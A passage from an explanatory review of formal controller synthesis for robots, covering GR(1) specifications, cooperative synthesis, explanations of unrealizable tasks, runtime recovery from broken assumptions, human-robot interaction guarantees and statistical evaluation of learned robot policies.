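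Ehlers and colleagues prevent this behavior with cooperative synthesis, which requires that, from every state of the controller, some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the robot's requirements. In their example on a 15-by-8 grid, a standard controller traps a moving obstacle in a corner, while a cooperative controller can trap it only temporarily.

Majumdar and colleagues similarly require that the environment always has some way left to fulfill its liveness assumptions. No GR(1) formula can express this requirement, because it concerns all the futures that remain possible, while a formula is evaluated on one sequence of events at a time. They therefore solve the game with four nested loops instead of three. For d alternating loops and n states, the standard bound on the running time grows like n to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded up. This is n² for both three and four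 loops, so the added requirement doesn't worsen the bound.

This is a good reason to use cooperative synthesis whenever the robot shares its space with people or other robots. The method can't help if the environment breaks an assumption without the robot's involvement, such as when a door jams.

### Repairing the mail formula

The mail robot's GR(1) formula has a loophole that lets an idle robot satisfy both printed goals if the package sensor keeps switching on and off. This does not involve breaking an assumption.

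A synthesized controller probably wouldn't stand still, because it also has to handle a sensor that stays on. But it could keep changing direction in the hallway, heading toward office B when the sensor turns on and toward the mail room when it turns off.

One repair is to assume that a sensed package stays sensed until the robot delivers it. With ○ for "next", the assumption is

□((SensePackage ∧ ¬(Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC))) ⇒ ○SensePackage)

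If the robot senses a package and never delivers it to office B or C, the reading now stays on forever. The delivery goal is then unmet at every later step, so the robot has to deliver. The assumption must mention offices B and C because otherwise the robot could "deliver" in office A, and the reading could then turn off.

The repair conflicts with another of the review's sample assumptions, that the sensor never detects a package while the robot is in the lounge. If the robot senses a package in the hallway and drives into the lounge without picking it up, the new assumption requires the reading to stay on, but the lounge assumption requires it to turn off. They can't both hold, so the robot satisfies the formula without delivering anything. Making an exception for the lounge in the new assumption wouldn't help, because the robot could then go there to turn the reading off. Cooperative synthesis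 rules out the trip to the lounge, since the trip would leave the environment no way to satisfy its assumptions.

### Explaining why synthesis failed

When a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing sensor values that prevents the robot from meeting the specification however it responds. Much of the feedback in the review depends on this counterexample. Raman and Kress-Gazit distinguish unrealizable specifications from unsatisfiable ones, which the robot cannot fulfill whatever the environment does. For example, a patrol of two disconnected rooms is unsatisfiable, while a patrol of two rooms connected by a door that someone could keep closed is only unrealizable.

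They also distinguish two ways the robot can lose the game. In a deadlock, the robot has no legal move left. In a livelock, it can keep moving but never reaches one of its goals. Their software finds deadlocks by starting with the states where the robot has no legal move and repeatedly adding states from which the environment can force the robot into that set. If the set comes to include an initial state, the environment can force a deadlock. The software finds the goal at fault in a livelock by adding goals one at a time until synthesis fails.

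The hide-and-seek task fails because of a deadlock. Suppose the robot is counting and the environment signals that the robot has found the other player. One rule then requires the robot to start hiding, but it must also keep counting until the whistle, and another rule forbids doing both. A person writing the instructions would probably miss this, since a robot that is counting isn't looking for anybody. Raman and Kress-Gazit repaired the task by adding the assumption that the robot does not find the other player while counting, and similar assumptions for hiding and seeking.

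A livelock is harder to demonstrate because no finite list of moves proves that the robot will never reach its goal. The software therefore offers an interactive game in which the user controls the robot. In one example, the robot starts on the deck of a house and has to keep visiting the porch. It may not enter the kitchen if it senses a person, or the living room if it senses fire, and every route to the porch passes through one of those rooms. At first, the software shows a person, which blocks the kitchen. When the user moves the robot to the bedroom, the person disappears and a fire blocks the living room. When the user moves the robot back to the deck, the situation is the same as before, which should make the reason for the failure clear.

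Users may also need a warning when synthesis succeeds. In another example, the robot must always avoid the porch but also visit it. The specification also assumes that the robot both hears and does not hear the whistle. Since this assumption is always false, any controller satisfies the formula. The algorithm returns a single-state controller in which the robot stays on the porch and counts forever. The software flags this controller as trivial. It also checks whether the robot can leave the environment without a legal move, which should reveal the lounge problem in the repaired mail task.

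The analysis detects every unrealizable or unsatisfiable robot specification but may miss some problems with the assumptions. Raman and Kress-Gazit demonstrated it on worked examples and did not study whether it helps users correct their instructions. It may also highlight more sentences than the user needs to see, whereas *Unsynthesizable Cores* pursues minimal explanations.

### Changing the task or the model

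The review also covers methods that suggest a repair, some of which search for the smallest revision that makes the task possible. For instance, Raman and Kress-Gazit describe a method by Fainekos that removes requirements to visit places the robot can't reach. But a small change to the formula may matter a great deal to the user. Dropping office C from a delivery round changes one symbol but leaves that office without its mail.

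Other methods keep the task and add environment assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) shows why the choice of assumption matters. In its example, a system has to grant requests, but the environment can block every grant by constantly sending "cancel". Assuming that "cancel" never occurs makes the specification realizable, but the synthesized system then ignores the signal. A weaker assumption requires the environment to eventually stop canceling if it has made a request and has not yet received a grant.

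Some added assumptions reflect the robot's physical limits. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* presents a way to generate these assumptions automatically and explain them to the user. In an example from Ehlers and colleagues, a robot is moving toward a door with too much momentum to stop, so the revised specification assumes that nobody closes the door at that point. The robot's guarantee then depends on people knowing and respecting this restriction.

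Another approach is to correct the abstraction and leave the specification unchanged. *Dynamics-Driven Adaptive Abstraction for Reactive High-Level Mission and Motion Planning* (DeCastro, Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2015) starts with a simple map of adjacent regions. The software synthesizes a controller for the map, then tries to compute a motion controller for each transition, with a verified bound on where the robot can go during the transition. If the robot can reach the next region only by straying into others, the software adds those regions to the possible outcomes. If it finds no motion controller, it removes the transition. It then repeats the synthesis, reusing the motion controllers that worked.

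They tried this on a simulated inspection robot that patrols four targets and stays at any target where it finds a defect. The robot has a limited turning radius and moves at constant speed, so it can't stop. The first synthesized controller required it to stay at target 1. The revised abstraction lets it loop out through a neighboring region and come back.

Finding a controller that the robot could carry out took seven realizability checks and 57 minutes on a laptop, with most of that time spent on the motion controllers. The software had to add five propositions to remember which region the robot had come from, which raised the time for one synthesis from under a second to about 80 seconds. The method is sound but not complete, because it overestimates where the robot might go and so may reject a task that the robot could perform. DeCastro and colleagues left to future work both physical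 experiments and feedback to users when changes to the abstraction make a task unrealizable.

Johnson and Kress-Gazit suggest revisions for cases where synthesis succeeds but sensor or motor errors make the robot unreliable. Their software can propose adding a safety rule, starting from a better position, improving a particular sensor or motor function, or removing a goal. For example, if one of two doors opens and closes more often, the software may suggest that the robot always avoid that door.

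Each kind of revision improved the robot's behavior in the example with the adversary. But adding safety rules or removing goals does not guarantee an improvement, since the new controller may have worse problems than the one it replaces. The search for safety rules is also slow, taking 475 seconds when the adversary could enter five regions and 3,526 seconds when it could enter eight.

Johnson and Kress-Gazit leave the decision to the user, partly because software that removed goals automatically could eventually remove them all, and the robot could then satisfy the specification by doing nothing.

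## Work from 2019 to 2026 on robots that meet conditions outside their model

The 2018 review left three issues to future research: how to build abstractions, how to combine synthesis with machine learning, and how to give guarantees when robots interact with people. According to the review, the techniques were also not yet widely used. Kress-Gazit and Lahijanian have since worked on these issues, and Kress-Gazit has also worked on what a robot should do when an environment assumption turns out to be false during a task.

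### Recovering from a broken assumption

A GR(1) guarantee no longer holds once an assumption is false. Feedback before execution doesn't help, because the specification was realizable when the robot started. Meng and Kress-Gazit therefore developed a recovery method that runs during the task (*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, 2024).

In their introductory example, an aisle and a walkway both connect an assembly area to a loading area. The robot must get from assembly to loading without ever being in the same region as an obstacle, which starts in the walkway. The designer assumes the obstacle never moves and gives the robot one skill, driving to the loading area through the aisle. While the robot is still in the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle.

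At each step, a monitor uses a logic solver to check whether the previous state, the skill the robot was running and the new state together contradict a safety assumption. Here they contradict "if the obstacle is in the walkway, it will still be there at the next step", so the software stops the skill. The monitor doesn't cover liveness assumptions, such as the assumption that a door will always reopen eventually, because no finite observation can contradict them.

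The software then relaxes the assumption just enough to allow the observed transition, replacing □ψ with □(ψ ∨ r), where r describes that transition. It makes the current state the new initial state, moves the interrupted goal to the front of the list, and runs synthesis again. If a controller exists, the robot continues with it. In the example none exists, because the robot's only skill leads through the blocked aisle.

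In that case, the software looks for new skills by randomly changing where existing skills start or lead until the specification becomes realizable. It then drops any new skill that the task doesn't need. In the example, the resulting skill is driving through the walkway. A motion planner looks for a physical path for the skill, and if it finds none, the software rules out that skill and continues searching.

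The robot has a guarantee again, but only for a model adjusted for one unexpected event. The new specification still assumes that the obstacle will stay in the aisle. If the obstacle returns to the walkway, the monitor detects another violation and the process starts over.

An earlier method by Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit also relaxes violated assumptions, but it prompts the user for help if the task becomes unrealizable. In the aisle example, the user would have to add the assumption that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would wait for it to leave. This works for a passing cart but not for a fallen shelf. The newer method doesn't require this assumption, but the robot must have another route.

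Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated their method on a Stretch, a small mobile robot with an arm. Its task was to take a cup to a loading table when the cup was empty and to an assembly table when it was full. Three assumptions failed during one run:

- A stone appeared where the robot was about to put down a block. The search took 16 seconds to find another place for the block.
- The cup became empty on the way to the assembly area, where empty cups were forbidden. The search took 10.7 seconds to find a way back, using two new skills where one would have been enough. In another run it found the single skill, but took 38 seconds.
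- A cone blocked the robot's usual route. Finding detours took 95 seconds.

Relaxing the assumption and synthesizing the new controller took at most about three seconds each time. A motion-capture system supplied the objects' positions and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard, so the demonstration did not test perception.

The method can't help if the robot's low-level controllers are too unreliable to carry out the new skill, or if the violation has already put the robot in a forbidden state, for example if the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is there. This kind of recovery is therefore more useful for blocked tasks than for sudden dangers.

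Random search also becomes very slow as the number of propositions grows. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The software prompts the model to describe the abstraction and the controller's behavior in English, then to propose new skills. A parser checks the format of each proposal, and the synthesis tool Slugs checks whether the proposed skills make the task realizable. If they don't, the software uses the environment's counterstrategy to identify which rule a skill would break or which goal remains out of reach. It sends this explanation to the model and prompts it for another proposal, for at most five rounds. The methods covered in the review gave similar explanations to human users.

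They tested this on 12 violations in four simulated workspaces, including an apartment where a robot does laundry and an emergency room that a swarm of robots patrols. With three runs per violation, the software found a repair in 35 of 36 runs. In the smallest workspace, the software took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for the random search. In the three larger workspaces, the random search never finished within its 50-minute limit. When the researchers removed the limit in one case, it ran for more than five hours before the computer ran out of memory. Without the feedback, the language model's success rate fell from 97% to 72%, and without the English descriptions it fell to 56%.

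Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison of running times may be unfair, because the language model ran on faster and better-optimized hardware and software. In the larger workspaces, the difference in running time is probably too big for this advantage to explain fully. A bad proposal from the language model doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the realizability check rejects it. But the check covers only the symbolic description of a skill, so the robot may still be unable to perform a skill that passes.

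Another approach is to include failures in the model from the start. Conner and colleagues synthesize controllers in which each capability, such as motion planning, reports success or failure, and the controller responds to a failure by retrying, choosing an alternative or stopping. They flew a quadcopter with such controllers. However, some ways of writing the assumptions about retries led to realizable specifications whose controllers could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. Their software therefore checks every synthesized controller for such cycles and blocks deployment if it finds one.

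### What a guarantee would have to assume about people

Assumptions about people are especially likely to fail. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020; published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021) is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It sets out what researchers would have to formalize before they could give guarantees about interaction. Its authors consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. They want designers to state explicitly what a guarantee assumes about the person, so that its limits are visible and the robot can fail gracefully when an assumption breaks.

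Specifications are hard to write because physical positions and speeds don't capture everything that matters. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright, but if it helps too much, the patient benefits less from the exercise. The safest way for a self-driving car to join a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is unreasonable on a busy road. Specifications would also need to distinguish degrees of failure. Briefly intruding on someone's personal space may not matter, while dropping an object that a person is helping to carry may damage the rest of the interaction.

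The specification also includes trust. People have to see that the robot is safe, which may require a larger margin than physical safety alone. When a person and a robot share control, the robot also needs a measure of how far it can rely on the person, who may be tired or unable to do the task.

Assumptions about human behavior are harder still, because people become less cautious with machines as they get used to them and leave less room around obstacles. An assumption such as "nobody steps within half a meter of the moving robot" might therefore be true in the first week and false after three months. The robot's behavior contributes to this change, much as a badly designed controller can make its own assumptions false. Cooperative synthesis would not prevent this unless the model included how people adapt.

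People also differ, so no single model describes a typical user. A simple general model may be enough for some purposes, such as driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when they detect that the driver is staring. Other tasks would need a model of the particular person's abilities and expectations.

Treating the person as an adversary avoids most of these assumptions, but it can make ordinary tasks unrealizable, as with the adversarial door. Tumova and colleagues note that researchers have also modeled people as collaborators or as agents with uncertain behavior. Those models make more tasks realizable, but the guarantee depends on people behaving as modeled.

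Kress-Gazit and her coauthors expect that designers will need to combine synthesis with verification, monitoring during execution, and testing. Synthesis requires the coarsest model of the four. Testing can handle the most realistic systems but gives no formal guarantee.

### Measuring learned policies

Testing matters most for policies that robots learn from human demonstrations, since these usually have no formal model. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) criticized the common practice of reporting only a success rate. Even the meaning of "success" can be unclear. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two counted it as a failure and one as a success.

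In one of their experiments at the Toyota Research Institute, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials, policy B in 11 of 17 and policy C in 4 of 23. Despite its low success rate, policy C flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, and its main problem was picking the pancake up afterward.

Policy A succeeded in 83% of trials and policy B in 65%, which suggests that A is better. To see how strongly the data support this, Kress-Gazit and colleagues first treated every possible success rate as equally likely, then updated on the results. They found an 11% probability that B was the better policy. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, the data would clearly favor A.

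The same calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 60% to 94% for policy A's true success rate. Showing that a robot meets a demanding target takes many more trials. The mail robot would have to make 58 successful deliveries in a row to give 95% confidence that it meets its target of more than 0.95.

Results from even a large number of trials may not hold under later conditions. In a shirt-folding experiment, one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganized, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If its chance of success were still 65% per trial, it would fail eight in a row only about once in 4,400 attempts, so some other relevant condition had almost certainly changed.

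A success rate from trials and a guarantee about a model therefore fail in different ways. Trials use the physical robot, so the success rate includes the effects of friction, lighting and anything else nobody modeled. But it applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and rare failures may never appear. A guarantee covers every behavior in the model, including rare ones, but not behavior outside it. Neither more trials in the old lab nor a proof about a model of that lab would have revealed that the policy would fail after the reorganization.

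Temporal logic can also help with testing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used STL to score robots that pushed a bowl across a table. The formula required the robot's hand to stay above a certain height whenever it was touching something. A contact sensor read about 20 when the hand touched nothing, and the formula counted readings above 100 as contact. Runs in which the hand missed the bowl therefore had a robustness score of about 80, far higher than the scores of runs in which it touched the bowl. The score was useful for finding those misses, but maximizing it would produce a robot that never touched the bowl.

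In the talk *When and why will my robot fail?*, Kress-Gazit described using STL to estimate the probability that a robot with noisy sensors will fail and to find examples of different failures.

Larger evaluations have followed. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a Toyota Research Institute team, reports 1,800 trials on physical robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The testers did not know which policy they were running. The team compared policies trained for one task with policies first trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then adjusted to the task.

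The policies with broad training did better overall. In simulation, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. Broad training seems to make policies more robust, but performance still fell on most tasks when conditions changed. The team warns against reading much into absolute success rates, since researchers can raise or lower them by changing a task's difficulty. The team aimed for a rate of about 50% on its own tasks.

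In a March 2026 talk at Carnegie Mellon University, *Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Kress-Gazit asked what role formal methods can and should play now that robots increasingly learn from data. She planned to describe how formal methods and data-driven learning could support each other.

### Building an abstraction from data

In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) compute a guarantee from recorded behavior for a system whose dynamics are unknown. They use many records of a state, a command and the state that followed to estimate how likely each next state is, and they bound the error of that estimate.

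They then divide the state space into cells and build an uncertain MDP, which allows a set of transition probabilities for each action. The set must cover both the estimation error and the error from treating each cell as one state. The algorithm plans for the worst case and returns a policy with lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target without entering a forbidden region.

The result contains two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the method reports, with 99% confidence, that a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 (invented numbers). If that bound is correct, random disturbances while the system is running make the policy fail at most 10% of the time. The bound itself could be wrong because the dataset was unrepresentative, but this happens at most 1% of the time.

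This is a more principled way to get a range of probabilities than asking a designer to guess one, but it relies on several assumptions. The samples must be independent, and the statistical method must be able to represent the true dynamics. The explicit error bound also requires a limit on how sharply the dynamics change between nearby states. The bound no longer applies if the system changes after the data is collected, as the lab did in the shirt-folding experiment. Gracia and Lahijanian tested the method on a temperature-control benchmark, which is much simpler than folding shirts from camera images.

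The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a related method by Skovbekk and colleagues for building abstractions of systems with unknown dynamics when the measurements are noisy.

### The state of the field in 2026

In their June 2026 tutorial, Tumova and colleagues describe several ways to deal with uncertainty on real robots. One is the control barrier function, which keeps a robot safe by restricting its commands from moment to moment. The designer chooses a function h that is positive or zero exactly when the state is safe. The controller may then use only commands for which

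rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose a robot must stay at least half a meter from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. If α(h) = h, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 meters per second from 2 meters away, but at only 0.1 meters per second from 0.6 meters away. At half a meter it may not move any closer.

This is fast enough to run while the robot moves, and it can enforce "always" requirements in STL. But the example assumes the robot can change speed instantly. Finding a valid function for a robot with limited motors and brakes is still an open problem. A safety condition may also conflict with reaching the goal.

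Other methods plan using the robot's estimate of its position and the uncertainty in that estimate. In one example, a robot's sensors work well in light areas and poorly in dark ones. The planner sends it through a light area to improve its estimate, and a specification can require it to move slowly while its position is uncertain. This makes progress on a problem that Lahijanian and colleagues left open in 2012. However, the example approximates the robot's uncertainty with a normal distribution.

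A third method, which Tumova's group tried on a model of an underwater vehicle, computes the largest disturbances under which the vehicle can still complete its task, and a controller for completing it under them. The designer doesn't have to guess how strong the currents will be. If such a guess is too high, there may be no plan that works, and if it is too low, the vehicle may be lost. An operator can compare the computed limits with the actual conditions and decide whether to launch. The designer still needs an accurate model of the vehicle.

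According to Tumova and colleagues, uncertainty, inaccurate models and heavy computation still limit the use of formal synthesis outside controlled settings. Teams of robots make the computation harder because the number of joint states grows rapidly with each added robot. Changing surroundings require either planning for every possibility, which is often inefficient, or reacting to changes as they happen, when a plan that guarantees success may no longer exist. In the researchers' own experiment, robots that push floating objects had to replan during execution because the original plan used a simplified model of the impacts.
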